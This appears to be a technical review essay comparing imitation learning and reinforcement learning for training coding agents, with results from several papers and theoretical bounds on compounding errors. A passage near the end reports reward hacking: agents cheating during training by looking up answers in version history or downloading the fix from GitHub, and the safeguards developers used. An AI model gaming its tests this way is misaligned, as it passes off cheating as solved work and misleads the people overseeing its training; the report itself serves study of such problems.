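For many tasks, checking a solution is much easier than producing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maze. A model can recognise a good route once it learns that the route must reach the goal without going through a wall. But to produce one, it has to know which way to go from every square, and demonstrations teach this only for the squares they pass through. Bug fixing looks similar, since the tests for a fix may be a few lines long, while finding and writing the fix can take an agent dozens of turns.

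Tests also add information that no recording of the teacher contains. When a student's fix fails a test suite, the student learns something about its own attempt.

Swamy and colleagues study a more puzzling case, in which the reward contains no new information. Many developers start from pairs of answers, each labelled with the one people preferred. They can train the model directly on these pairs, for example with DPO. Or they can use the pairs to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then have the main model generate answers and learn from their scores. The second route should have no advantage, because the reward model is trained only on the pairs, and processing data can lose information but never add any. Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes lead to the same model under idealised conditions.

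In a test on writing short summaries, letting a model practise against a reward model worked better than training it directly on recorded preference pairs. Researchers started both versions from the same model, used the same pairs and trained both with DPO. In the practice version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o judged the results and preferred the summaries from the model that had practised. The advantage was 10 to 12 percentage points and stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the data.

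Their explanation is that a simple rule takes fewer examples to learn than a complicated one. A reward model can learn what makes a summary good from a limited number of pairs. Practice then only has to search the ways of writing that do well under that rule, whereas direct training has to search all ways of writing. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the summariser picked out good summaries nearly as well as one of equal size.

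The explanation also predicts when practice should stop helping, and the researchers tested this. When the summaries were only two words long, writing one was barely harder than judging one, and practice improved the result by about one point at most. The researchers also replaced the judge with a formula that counts how many words match a reference summary in the same order. To apply that formula, a reward model must in effect encode the reference, and a model that encodes the reference can write it out. Practice brought no improvement in this test.

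These experiments are careful, but they support the case against imitation only indirectly. Both versions learned from preferences rather than by copying demonstrations, although Swamy and colleagues argue that similar reasoning applies to SFT. They expect a larger advantage on agentic tasks but did not test any. Their explanation also implies that the advantage would disappear with unlimited data, so if they are right, imitation can reach the same level as practice but needs more examples.

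### Adding practice to imitation

The most direct test is to train an agent by imitation until it stops improving, then see whether RL improves it further. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. The team started with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which resolved 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified, and trained it on about 60,000 examples from two teachers, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6. They used only successful recordings of tasks that the teachers sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The resulting model resolved 57.8%. Beyond 48,000 examples, more data brought little improvement.

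Further training with RL on similar tasks then raised the larger model's score to 61.4%, and a 4-billion-parameter student improved from 27.6% to 33.4%. The larger model gained 3.6 points, or 18 of 500 tasks. That is more than the run-to-run variation Shen and colleagues measured for similar agents, but much less than the 51.6 points gained from imitation.

Unlike SFT on successful recordings, the RL stage also trains on failures. Its variant of GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average of the other three at the same task, so if only one attempt succeeds, it gets an advantage of 1 and each failure gets −1/3.

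RL also changed the agent's behaviour. Song and colleagues had removed all recordings longer than 100 turns, and adding more recordings during SFT shortened the agent's average attempt from about 115 turns to 94. After RL, the most common length was between 120 and 140 turns, and the agent ran more commands and edited files more often before it submitted. It had gone beyond anything in its recordings, but only by testing and revising for longer. RL also allowed attempts of up to 150 turns and a longer context than SFT did, so some of the gain may come from practice on longer attempts rather than from the reward.

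This required some care with the reward. Early in RL, about 20% of attempts ran out of turns or context before the agent submitted anything, often because it kept writing new tests for code it had already fixed. About a quarter of these unfinished attempts contained a correct fix. Giving them a reward of zero caused training to collapse. Song and colleagues solved the problem by automatically submitting the agent's work at the limit and giving half a point if it passed. An outcome reward can discourage correct work if it depends on the agent submitting that work itself.

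### Practice without a teacher

RL can also improve an agent that has no recordings to learn from. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SKYRL-AGENT*, trained Qwen3-32B on 4,500 programming tasks with RL alone and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 24.4% to 39.4%. They also tested an agent of the same size that had learned from about 5,000 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it scored 38% in the same scaffold. The two agents started from different base models, so their similar scores don't show that the methods are equally good, but the 15-point gain from RL shows that a model can improve a lot without a teacher.

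The agent still had help during training, because with only a command line it left 50 of 64 training tasks unsolved in one example, and RL had little to reinforce. Cao and colleagues gave it a better tool for searching code, with suggestions about what to search for next. They also added hints when a command failed or when the agent was about to run out of steps. They removed the search tool for the final test, and the agent did about as well without it. The training therefore included human knowledge about how to work through a codebase, supplied through tools and hints rather than demonstrations.

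They had less success with an agent that operates a desktop computer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 tasks. Its training reward rose steadily, but its score on validation tasks barely changed. We can't conclude much about RL in general from so few tasks and such a small model, but the result does show that a rising reward doesn't always mean a better agent.

### Three ways to train one student

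In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared imitation, RL and a combination of the two on one student model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. They tested it on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench that covers several programming languages, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which was not used in training.

Their RL uses self-play, in which one copy of the model plants bugs in working code and another tries to fix them. This supplies endless tasks, but most were useless for training. In a trial with four attempts at each of 63 tasks, the student failed every attempt on 47 tasks and succeeded every time on three. GRPO learns only from differences in outcome between attempts at the same task, so those 50 tasks (79.4%) provided no training signal.

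The teacher, Qwen3.6-35B, solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once in four attempts. In the method Liang and colleagues built around such cases, the student first imitates the teacher on tasks that the student always fails and the teacher solves at least half the time. The student then attempts its tasks again, and those it now solves some of the time go into RL. In a small check, three of five tasks that the student had always failed became usable for RL.

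| Training | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Imitation of the teacher | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| Self-play RL | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play RL with teacher recordings | 29.9% | 14.7% |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |
| The teacher itself | 38.5% | 42.1% |

On bug fixing, plain imitation did better than self-play RL and came within a point of the full method, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. But imitation used more than 6,500 training examples, while SWE-growth started from only 101 real bug reports. The ranking was different on the terminal tasks, where imitation alone left the student slightly worse than before, although that drop is also within the variation between runs.

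Another experiment is fairer because every version started from the same checkpoint. In the first round of training, imitation alone reached 29.1% on SWE-bench Pro, RL alone 28.5%, and both together 30.2%. In the second round, which began from that 30.2% model, imitation alone added 0.2 points, RL alone 1.2, and both together 1.5. The differences are small and there were only two rounds, but the results fit the idea that imitation helps most at the start and RL helps more once the model can solve some of its tasks.

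Liang and colleagues also looked for signs that the student had surpassed its teacher. After one round, it solved 20 tasks that neither the teacher nor the original student had solved. However, of the 721 tasks, it newly solved 65 and failed 44 that it had solved before. With so many results changing in both directions, many of the 20 were probably due to luck.

They then repeated the experiment with a teacher slightly weaker overall than the student. The trained student solved 208 of 688 tasks, compared with 195 before training and 192 for the teacher. This is better evidence against a strict ceiling, since even a weaker teacher can be better at particular tasks. With the strong teacher, however, every version of the student remained well below the teacher, so the comparison is more informative about catching up with a teacher than about overtaking one.

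### New abilities or more reliable ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest challenge to the case for RL. It tests whether RL lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before. It gives models many attempts at each problem and measures pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

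RL can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. On a test with two problems, for example, a model might solve the first 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time before RL. After RL, it might solve the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt per problem, its average score would rise from 26% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

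Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models beat their base models at mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up and passed them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's successful solutions to 25 of the hardest arithmetic problems it solved, and found sound reasoning for 24 of them. The RL-trained models' reasoning was also fairly probable under the base model.

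They found that models trained to imitate a stronger teacher could solve problems that their base model could not, whereas RL did not extend models' abilities in this way. This nearly reverses the argument for outcome rewards, since it suggests that new abilities come from the teacher and that RL only makes existing ones more reliable.

Song and colleagues' results partly fit this view. They had their agents attempt each task eight times and used a checker, a model trained to predict test results, to choose the best attempt. The imitation-trained agent rose from 57.8% to 70.2% and the RL-trained agent from 61.4% to 70.8%, so RL's lead shrank from 3.6 points to 0.6. This may be partly because both agents were approaching the limit of what the checker could pick out. The checker also reads the test cases, which an agent fixing a real bug would not normally have. But if RL had taught the agent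 to solve many new kinds of bug, we would expect more of the gap to remain.

Yue and colleagues tested only tasks that a model answers in a single turn, and they named interaction over many turns as a possible way past the limit. Later work suggests they were right. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied the number of attempts and the number of turns an agent could take with its tools. The RL-trained agent stayed ahead of its base model, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. SFT on matched data instead reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve. They conclude that the benefit came from the agent's own exploration rather than from exposure to the data. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also reports that RL-trained agents stay ahead as the number of attempts grows.

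RL could expand what an agent can do by making its existing skills more reliable. Imagine a task with fifty steps, all of which must go right, and a model that gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost never be enough. If RL raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete the task about once in 13 attempts. It has learned no new steps, but it can now complete a task that was practically out of reach. The distinction between reliability and ability matters less as tasks get longer.

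The survey *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes agents as still largely bound by the limits of their base models. It attributes this to rare rewards, the enormous number of possible actions, and the model learning only from its own attempts. The last two reasons apply fully to long tasks. An agent that never succeeds by chance never receives a reward to learn from, as happened on the 47 failed tasks in the trial by Liang and colleagues.

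One remedy is to reintroduce a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses repeated attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. A teacher then provides guidance on those problems, and RL consolidates what the model learned from that guidance. The method raised scores with both one attempt and 256 attempts for several families of base model. But the new ways of reasoning came from the teacher, so the method is less useful to a developer whose model is already the best available.

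## The case that imitation borrows its skill from reinforcement learning

A third position holds that agents trained by SFT alone do well because they copy teachers that learned from outcome rewards. On this view, imitation still depends on RL, but the RL took place during the training of an earlier model, often at another company. A developer's success with imitation therefore shows that the developer can rely on someone else's RL, not that RL is unnecessary.

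SERA's students learned well from recordings that nobody had checked with tests. Shen and colleagues suggest that even an incorrect attempt can show useful skills, such as how to turn an intention into an edit. But the teacher must already have those skills, and how it learned to program matters more when filtering the recordings matters less. If its developers used test results to teach it those skills, then test results indirectly shaped SERA's data.

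### What developers report about the teachers

SERA's first teacher, GLM-4.5-Air, comes from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai). *GLM-4.5* (GLM-4.5 Team, 2025), the technical report on this model and a larger one, describes RL for two kinds of agent. A search agent earned a reward for a correct final answer. A coding agent worked mainly on software problems with tests, and its reward depended on the test results. If the agent wrote a tool call in the wrong format, the attempt ended at once with a reward of zero. As in GRPO, the developers compared each attempt's reward with the average across attempts at the same task.

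SERA's final version learned from GLM-4.6. The model card for *GLM-4.6* refers readers to the GLM-4.5 report, and this suggests that the two models were trained similarly. In *Z.ai GLM-4.6*, a talk about the newer model, Z.ai researcher Zhang (2025) said that a coding agent needs, among other things, RL that can cope with slow tools.

Alibaba's Qwen team developed SWE-Lego's teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B. In an announcement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the team describes "long-horizon RL" in which the model used tools to solve real-world tasks over many turns. According to The Decoder's *Qwen3-Coder is Alibaba's most agentic coding model to date*, Alibaba built a system that could run 20,000 environments in parallel.

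SWE-Master had two teachers, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (MiniMax, 2026) describes an RL system for long agent trajectories, with rewards that depend on the type of coding task. A bug fix must make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. A new feature must pass the tests that its original programmers added with it. A speed improvement must make the code measurably faster. The document covers every version from M2 to M2.7, so some of this may apply only to versions after M2.

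| Student | Teacher | Outcome rewards in the teacher's training |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego | Qwen3-Coder-480B | RL on multi-turn tasks with tools |
| SERA, earlier version | GLM-4.5-Air | RL rewarded by correct answers and passing tests |
| SERA, final version | GLM-4.6 | Probably similar to GLM-4.5 |
| SWE-Master, SFT stage | MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6 | For M2, RL with test-based rewards |

Every teacher in the table comes from a developer that has used RL to train coding agents.

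Other student models were trained on recordings from closed models. SWE-smith used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, and raised a 14-billion-parameter model from 4.0% to 30.0% on SWE-bench Verified with about 3,700 recordings. Outside researchers can collect recordings from such models but can't run versions from earlier in training to find out what each stage contributed.

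The student model may also have been trained with RL before it imitates anything. GLM-4.5, which learned from LIMI's 78 demonstrations, had already been through the agent training described above, so the demonstrations may have drawn out skills it had already learned through RL.

### Copying a large model or training a small one

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains the best-known comparison between copying an RL-trained model and using RL directly. The company DeepSeek used RL to train a very large model on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. It then used SFT alone to train smaller open-weight models to imitate the large model's written reasoning. It also ran large-scale RL directly on one of the small models, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the version of the Qwen model trained by imitation scored 72.6%,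 and the version trained directly with RL scored 47.0%.

For anyone who wants a good 32-billion-parameter model, this is a strong argument for imitation. But the teacher had about 20 times as many parameters and had learned by RL, so the experiment compares RL on a large model, followed by imitation, with RL on a small model. It suggests that a developer should spend an RL budget on the most capable model available and then train smaller models to imitate it. It doesn't show how well the small model would have done with a teacher that hadn't been trained with RL.

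The problems also needed only a written answer, with no tools or interactive environment. The gap may be smaller on longer tasks, since Cao and colleagues' RL-trained coding agent roughly matched one trained by imitation.

### Specialists trained by RL and merged by imitation

Developers of open-weight models now use imitation in their own training to combine skills learned in several RL runs. The GLM-4.5 team trained separate experts for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat. Each expert began with a small amount of SFT to give it enough basic skill for RL to build on. After RL, the experts produced examples, which the team used to train a single new model.

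The team collected millions of examples in this way. It discarded wrong answers where it could check them objectively, and for tool use it kept trajectories that reached the expected final state. It then trained the base model on the remaining examples with SFT, and finished with more RL to improve general behaviour and remove faults such as repetition.

GLM-4.5-Air, the teacher of SERA's earlier version, was itself trained partly by imitation. A coding expert model was first trained with RL, using test results as the reward. GLM-4.5-Air then imitated that expert, and SERA imitated GLM-4.5-Air. Imitation seems to be a good way to pass on skill if so much of it can survive two rounds of copying. But we can easily miss the role of RL if we look only at the last round.

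The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a similar plan for a smaller coding model, which has 80 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. After an initial SFT stage, the Qwen team made four experts: one each for web development, working in different coding tools, single-turn programming questions, and software engineering. It used RL for the last two. It then distilled all four into one model so that users wouldn't need a system to route each request to the right expert.

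The software engineering expert was trained on real and synthetic problems, with a reward for completing the task. The team left out tasks that were too easy and failures that seemed to come from noise. It also penalised attempts that ran past the turn limit and reduced the probability of the tokens in a malformed tool call. During RL, the average attempt grew from 50 turns to 130, much as SWE-Master's attempts became longer. A student that copies such an expert can start with long recordings of testing and revising, and doesn't have to learn from its own rewards that the extra work helps.

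The merged model resolved between 70.6% and 71.3% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in three scaffolds. RL had influenced the model even before its own experts were trained. Before any SFT, the Qwen team removed failed attempts from a set of agent trajectories generated by Qwen3-Coder-480B, the same teacher that SWE-Lego used, and trained the model on the rest.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes a move to RL in which agents learn continuously from varied long tasks. *Work Agents*, an October 2026 survey, reports that developers also use on-policy distillation to combine specialised skills or to keep them from fading between training stages. In this method, the student acts for itself, and each token it writes is scored using the teacher's probabilities.

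The developers with the most experience of both methods use rewards to improve a skill and imitation to move it from one model to another. Speed is another reason to alternate between them. The GLM-4.5 team found RL on agent tasks slow, so when a run levelled off, it replaced the agent's original SFT data with outputs from the RL-trained version. Training on those outputs produced a better starting model, and the team resumed RL from there with harder tasks.

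### Whether the teacher's RL made the difference

SERA copies a good teacher, GLM-4.6, so it should do well whether RL is the only practical way to produce a teacher that good or RL added little to skill that came from pretraining and ordinary SFT. The student's success therefore doesn't show which of these is true. It shows that a developer can pass on an existing skill without rewarding the student, but it is almost no evidence about training without outcome rewards in the strictest sense, in which the teacher also learned without them.

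The table of teachers has the same limitation in the other direction, because a teacher that has had RL may owe most of its skill to something else. MiniMax published one figure that is weak evidence of this. In an experiment on how the model should process long texts, a model of M2's size scored 54.7% on SWE-bench Verified after SFT. The later MiniMax-M2.1 scored between 70.4% and 74.8% in the Qwen team's tests with three scaffolds. RL can account for at most part of the 16-to-20-point difference, since the versions, data and scaffolds also differed. So a model of this kind may already be a competent agent before RL. But the SFT data could include recordings from models that had been through RL, in which case the 54.7% also depends partly on outcome rewards.

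A direct test would compare recordings from the same model just before and just after RL. Both versions would attempt the same tasks in the same scaffold, and researchers would train identical student models on equal numbers of recordings from each. The version after RL would probably succeed more often and on harder tasks, so researchers would need to make the comparison twice, once with all recordings and once with only successful recordings of the same tasks. If the students trained on the matched successes did equally well, the teacher's RL would mainly have made good recordings easier to collect. If the student of the RL-trained version still did better, RL would have changed how the teacher works in a way that the student can copy.

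Two published experiments kept the teacher fixed and varied the tasks, so they can't show what the teacher's RL contributed. Shen and colleagues compared their method, SERA, with SWE-smith by training Qwen3-32B on 4,776 recordings from each, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher for both. The student scored 30.0% with SERA's data and 25.3% with SWE-smith's. Liang, Lyu and colleagues ran a similar comparison using an older teacher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 400 successful recordings per method. Their student scored 8.2%, compared with 7.8% for one trained on tasks from R2E-Gym, an earlier collection.

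R2E-Gym and SWE-Next allow a looser comparison between teachers. The R2E-Gym recordings came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the main SWE-Next recordings came from the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 14.4% after training on 3,300 of the older recordings and 17.4% after training on 3,700 of the newer ones. A student twice that size scored 26.8% and 30.0%. If newer teachers benefit from much more RL, we might have expected a difference of more than about three points, especially since the newer recordings also used different tasks. But a few thousand recordings may be too few to show what a better teacher can offer, as with SERA's two teachers.

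The GLM-4.5 team came closer to the right experiment when it replaced its SFT data. The team first trained its agent on a starter set of data, improved it with RL, and then used the improved agent's outputs as new SFT data. It reports that the resulting SFT model was better than the first. This is some evidence that RL improves a teacher's recordings, and it comes from developers who could see both versions. But the original data included tool-use recordings from other models, so the two sets could differ in ways besides whether the teacher had just been through RL.

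Models free of any influence from outcome rewards are also getting harder to find. The trajectories that Qwen3-Coder-Next trained on before SFT came from an RL-trained teacher. GLM-4.5 also trained on synthetic agent trajectories, and on reasoning written by another reasoning model, before its own SFT and RL. A checkpoint from just before RL can therefore have skills that RL produced in an earlier model. An experiment with such a checkpoint would measure only the effect of the latest round of RL, which is a useful but narrower question. Testing the strictest sense properly would require a teacher that got none of its skills from RL, directly or through another model, such as a person.

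### When extra attempts could replace RL

RL might matter mainly because it raises the teacher's success rate. If a teacher solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average to produce one successful recording. A developer could then use a weaker teacher without RL training and run more attempts.

Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview*, a large public collection, contains 258,134 trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-480B, of which 155,144 passed the tests for their tasks, or about 1.7 attempts per success. A teacher that succeeded a tenth as often would need about 17 attempts per success, which is expensive but possible.

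If a model without RL succeeds only once in 10,000 attempts, few developers could afford to collect a large set of successful recordings from it. Long tasks are more likely to have success rates this low, so it seems plausible that upstream RL is a convenience for short bug fixes and much closer to a necessity for tasks that take hundreds of turns.

This approach would show that a teacher can do without RL, but it still uses outcomes, because the developer has to run the tests to find the rare successes. Shen and colleagues' unverified recordings didn't need that check, but they came from a capable teacher. Unverified recordings from a teacher that almost always fails would probably be much less useful.

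### What changes when the reward moves upstream

Even if imitation depends on earlier RL, several projects can benefit from a single RL run. Qwen3-Coder-480B has supplied recordings for SWE-Lego, CoderForge-Preview, a Nebius collection of 67,074 trajectories, and Qwen3-Coder-Next. Only the teacher's developer needed the infrastructure to train it. A small team can therefore do useful work that it couldn't have done by RL. According to Shen and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Air can run in full on eight high-end GPUs.

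The saving from imitation is temporary, and the developer of the best model doesn't get it. A student trained on last year's teacher falls behind, so someone has to train a new teacher. Z.ai has already developed new RL methods for GLM-5.

Moving RL upstream also means that fewer developers decide what to reward. This could make oversight easier, since fewer developers would need to get their tests and safeguards right. But their mistakes matter more, because one teacher model can pass a bad habit to many students. The student's developer usually can't see the rewards that shaped the teacher. If the teacher is closed, its owner can also change or withdraw it.

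A clearer advantage is that developers can examine recordings before training on them. When Tao and colleagues stopped their teacher from cheating by looking up answers in the version history, the share of valid attempts in a trial fell only from 31% to 30%.

The Qwen team had a harder time with the same problem during RL. Before training its software engineering expert, the team removed the obvious routes to the answer. As the agent became more capable, it found new ones, such as reconnecting the local copy of a repository to GitHub or downloading the fix with another command. The team couldn't cut off the network because agents need it for legitimate work such as installing packages. Instead, it blocked any command that contained both a repository link and a term for accessing the network, and told the agent why. The team then inspected trajectories by hand and found that the rule had effectively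 stopped the cheating.

In RL, the agent keeps adapting to whatever the environment rewards, including loopholes that nobody expected. Because a set of recordings is fixed, a developer who learns of a new form of cheating can search it again and remove the affected recordings before training another student.

This safeguard has practical limits. Nobody will read all 258,134 trajectories in CoderForge-Preview, so developers have to rely on automated checks, which mostly find problems that someone thought to look for. Shen and colleagues also note that providers of closed models often hide the full reasoning, so a developer who copies such a model may see what it did at each turn without seeing why.

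## Whether an imitator's errors compound over long tasks

An agent that learned from recordings of a good teacher has mostly seen tasks that were going well. If it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, such as editing the wrong file, it enters a situation the recordings hardly cover. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the situations it was trained on. This gap between the teacher's situations and the agent's, called covariate shift, matters for long tasks because they give the agent more chances to make a first mistake and more turns in which that mistake can lead to others.

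### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a mathematical bound on how much an imitator's errors compound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task takes $T$ turns and each wasted turn adds a penalty of 1. Let $\epsilon$ be the student's average error rate per turn, meaning how often it would choose a different action from the teacher in situations the teacher reaches. SFT on the teacher's recordings directly lowers the error rate only in those situations, because the recordings contain no others.

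As long as the student has agreed with the teacher on every turn so far, it is still in one of the teacher's situations, so this error rate applies. Over the whole task, its chance of ever leaving the teacher's path is therefore at most $T\epsilon$. Once it has left, the recordings guarantee nothing about what it will do. In the worst case it wastes every remaining turn, which costs at most $T$. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives

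$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the student's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the teacher's. If a task is twice as long, the extra cost can be four times as high.

Errors do compound on some tasks. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the example of predicting a sequence in which each answer builds on the one before. A wrong answer makes the later ones wrong too, until another mistake cancels it. With an error rate of 1%, a predictor that is always given the correct previous answer averages about half a mistake in 50 steps and two in 200. By the paper's formula, a predictor that builds on its own answers averages about 9 mistakes in 50 steps and 76 in 200.

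The result for an agent depends heavily on whether it can recover. The table below assumes that an agent on the right track has a 1% chance of leaving it at each turn. In the last two rows, an agent that has left the track also has a fixed chance of returning at each turn.

| | 50 turns | 200 turns |
|---|---|---|
| On track at the end, no recovery | 61% | 13% |
| Average turns spent off track, no recovery | 11 | 114 |
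| On track at the end, 5% chance of recovery per turn | 84% | 83% |
| On track at the end, 20% chance of recovery per turn | 95% | 95% |

If an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each turn and can't recover, it wastes about ten times as many turns on a 200-turn task as on a 50-turn one. With even a modest chance of recovery, the share of turns it wastes barely depends on the task's length. Real agents are somewhere in between, since they can undo a bad edit but may not be able to restore a deleted file. If one mistake in ten is permanent and the agent quickly fixes the rest, it has about an 82% chance of getting through 200 turns without a permanent mistake.

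Ross and colleagues prove a general version of this. If any single mistake would set the teacher back by at most $u$ turns, the student's mistakes set it back by at most $uT\epsilon$ turns on average, which grows only in proportion to the task length $T$. Here $\epsilon$ is the student's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, including those its mistakes lead to. To keep $\epsilon$ low, the student has to know how to recover from its mistakes, and it can't copy a recovery from a teacher that never needed one.

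Teachers make some mistakes, so their recordings contain some recoveries. Dang and colleagues examined the successful attempts of their imitation-trained terminal agents. When they trained on the first 12,000 tokens of each recording, the agent succeeded in 111 attempts, and in 82 of these it ran into the failure that the task was built around, then diagnosed and fixed it. When they trained on only the first 4,000 tokens, it recovered in this way 61 times. An imitator can therefore learn to recover from some errors, and training on more of each recording seems to help. These counts cover only successful attempts, so they don't measure how often an agent made an error and never recovered.

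### How far students drift from their teacher

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) directly measured covariate shift in coding agents in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. The students were the two SWE-smith models, trained on recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers generated 50 runs with each model on ten randomly chosen bug-fixing tasks. At every turn, they used another model to turn the history so far into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories got similar numbers. They used these lists to measure the distance between the students' histories and the teacher's.

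The distance dipped slightly over the first ten turns, rose sharply until about turn 30, and then rose more slowly. Different samples of the teacher's own runs stayed close to each other throughout. So even after imitation training, the students drifted further as the task went on.

This is good evidence that the shift exists but weaker evidence that it does harm, because a student that fixes a bug in a different but equally good way also moves away from the teacher's histories. Ten tasks is also a small sample.

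### A theorem in favour of plain imitation

The quadratic bound encouraged researchers to develop methods that consult the teacher during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that plain imitation can do much better than the bound suggests. They analysed training with the logarithmic loss, which is the usual loss in SFT. Suppose the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation, and the student trains on $n$ of its trajectories. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

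$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

$V$ is the expected total reward, $\pi^*$ is the teacher and $\hat{\pi}$ is the trained student. $R$ is the highest total reward a task can give, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student could learn. The student never sees the reward, which only measures how well it does after training.

The formula doesn't include the number of turns. On a pass-or-fail task, $R$ is 1. If a student could learn any of 1,000 policies, then 1,000 recordings would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the student's success rate is within 8.5 percentage points of the teacher's, whether the task takes 50 turns or 5,000.

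This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which takes the error rate per turn as given. A recording of 200 turns contains four times as many examples as one of 50 turns, so a student trained on the same number of recordings can reach a lower error rate per turn. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.25%, the chance of getting through 200 turns without a mistake is 61%, the same as for 50 turns at 1%.

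The proof uses the chance that the student and teacher disagree at least once in a run. This chance is the same whichever of them is in control, because the run is identical up to their first disagreement. So a student that rarely departs from the teacher's recordings will also rarely depart from the teacher's path when it acts on its own.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks to imitate an expert on tasks of different lengths. For a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the performance gap between the network and the expert did not grow with task length. But it did grow when the task was to close a series of open brackets in the correct order. The researchers explain that longer bracket sequences need a more complex policy, so the network had more to learn.

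### Whether language agents meet the assumptions

Language agents meet several of the theorem's conditions. They train with the logarithmic loss, a pass-or-fail task limits the total reward, and they use the same network at every turn. The shared network matters because a student that learned a separate policy for each turn would need more recordings as tasks got longer.

The assumption that the student can represent the teacher's policy exactly is much harder to defend. SERA's student, for example, was less than a tenth the size of its teacher. Foster and colleagues show that if the closest policy available to the student still differs from the teacher's at some fraction of turns, a simpler form of cloning can again lose reward in proportion to the task's length, and more recordings won't remove the loss. They also prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on length in this way, for students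 that can closely match the teacher's probabilities over whole trajectories. But longer trajectories are probably harder for a small student to match.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. When the teacher does this, the guarantee for pass-or-fail tasks still doesn't depend on the task's length, but it improves more slowly with data. Halving the gap between the imitator's performance and the teacher's may take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many.

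The bracket test is probably closest to an agent's situation. A walking robot does much the same thing at step 1,000 as at step 10, but an agent that rebuilds a large program has to keep track of earlier decisions, interpret unexpected results and change its plan. Such long tasks demand more skill as well as more turns. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt that length alone makes imitation fail, but it doesn't guarantee that a small model can learn a long and difficult task from a fixed number of recordings.

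Foster and colleagues also describe cases in which consulting the teacher helps. In one, the teacher's first action is hard to copy, but a simple second action makes up for getting the first one wrong. A student with only recordings has to copy the difficult action, while one that can ask for help after its own first attempt only has to learn the correction. Something similar could happen when an agent searches a codebase badly but could easily run a better search next.

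### Asking the teacher about the student's mistakes

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a method that Ross and colleagues designed to teach such corrections. It works in rounds.

1. The teacher does some tasks, and the student trains on the recordings.
2. The student attempts tasks itself. The teacher may take over some turns so that early attempts don't go hopelessly wrong.
3. In every situation that comes up, the teacher supplies the action it would take. The student's own action may be the one that actually runs.
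4. The developer adds these situations and the teacher's answers to all the earlier data, and trains the student again.
5. After several rounds, the developer keeps the version that does best on a separate test.

If the student edits the wrong line of a script, for example, the teacher might say to undo the edit. This gives the student an example of how to recover from a mistake it actually makes. Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, DAgger produces a policy whose shortfall relative to the teacher grows in proportion to the task's length when mistakes are recoverable. In one of their tests, a person taught the policy to steer a car in a racing game.

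In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to bug fixing. They used two small Qwen3 models as students and the larger Qwen3-Coder-30B as the teacher. Each turn ran either the student's or the teacher's action, chosen at random, and the teacher's share fell during training. The student trained on the teacher's answers at every turn. In a variant, the student took the first part of each attempt and the teacher finished it.

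| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on teacher recordings | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
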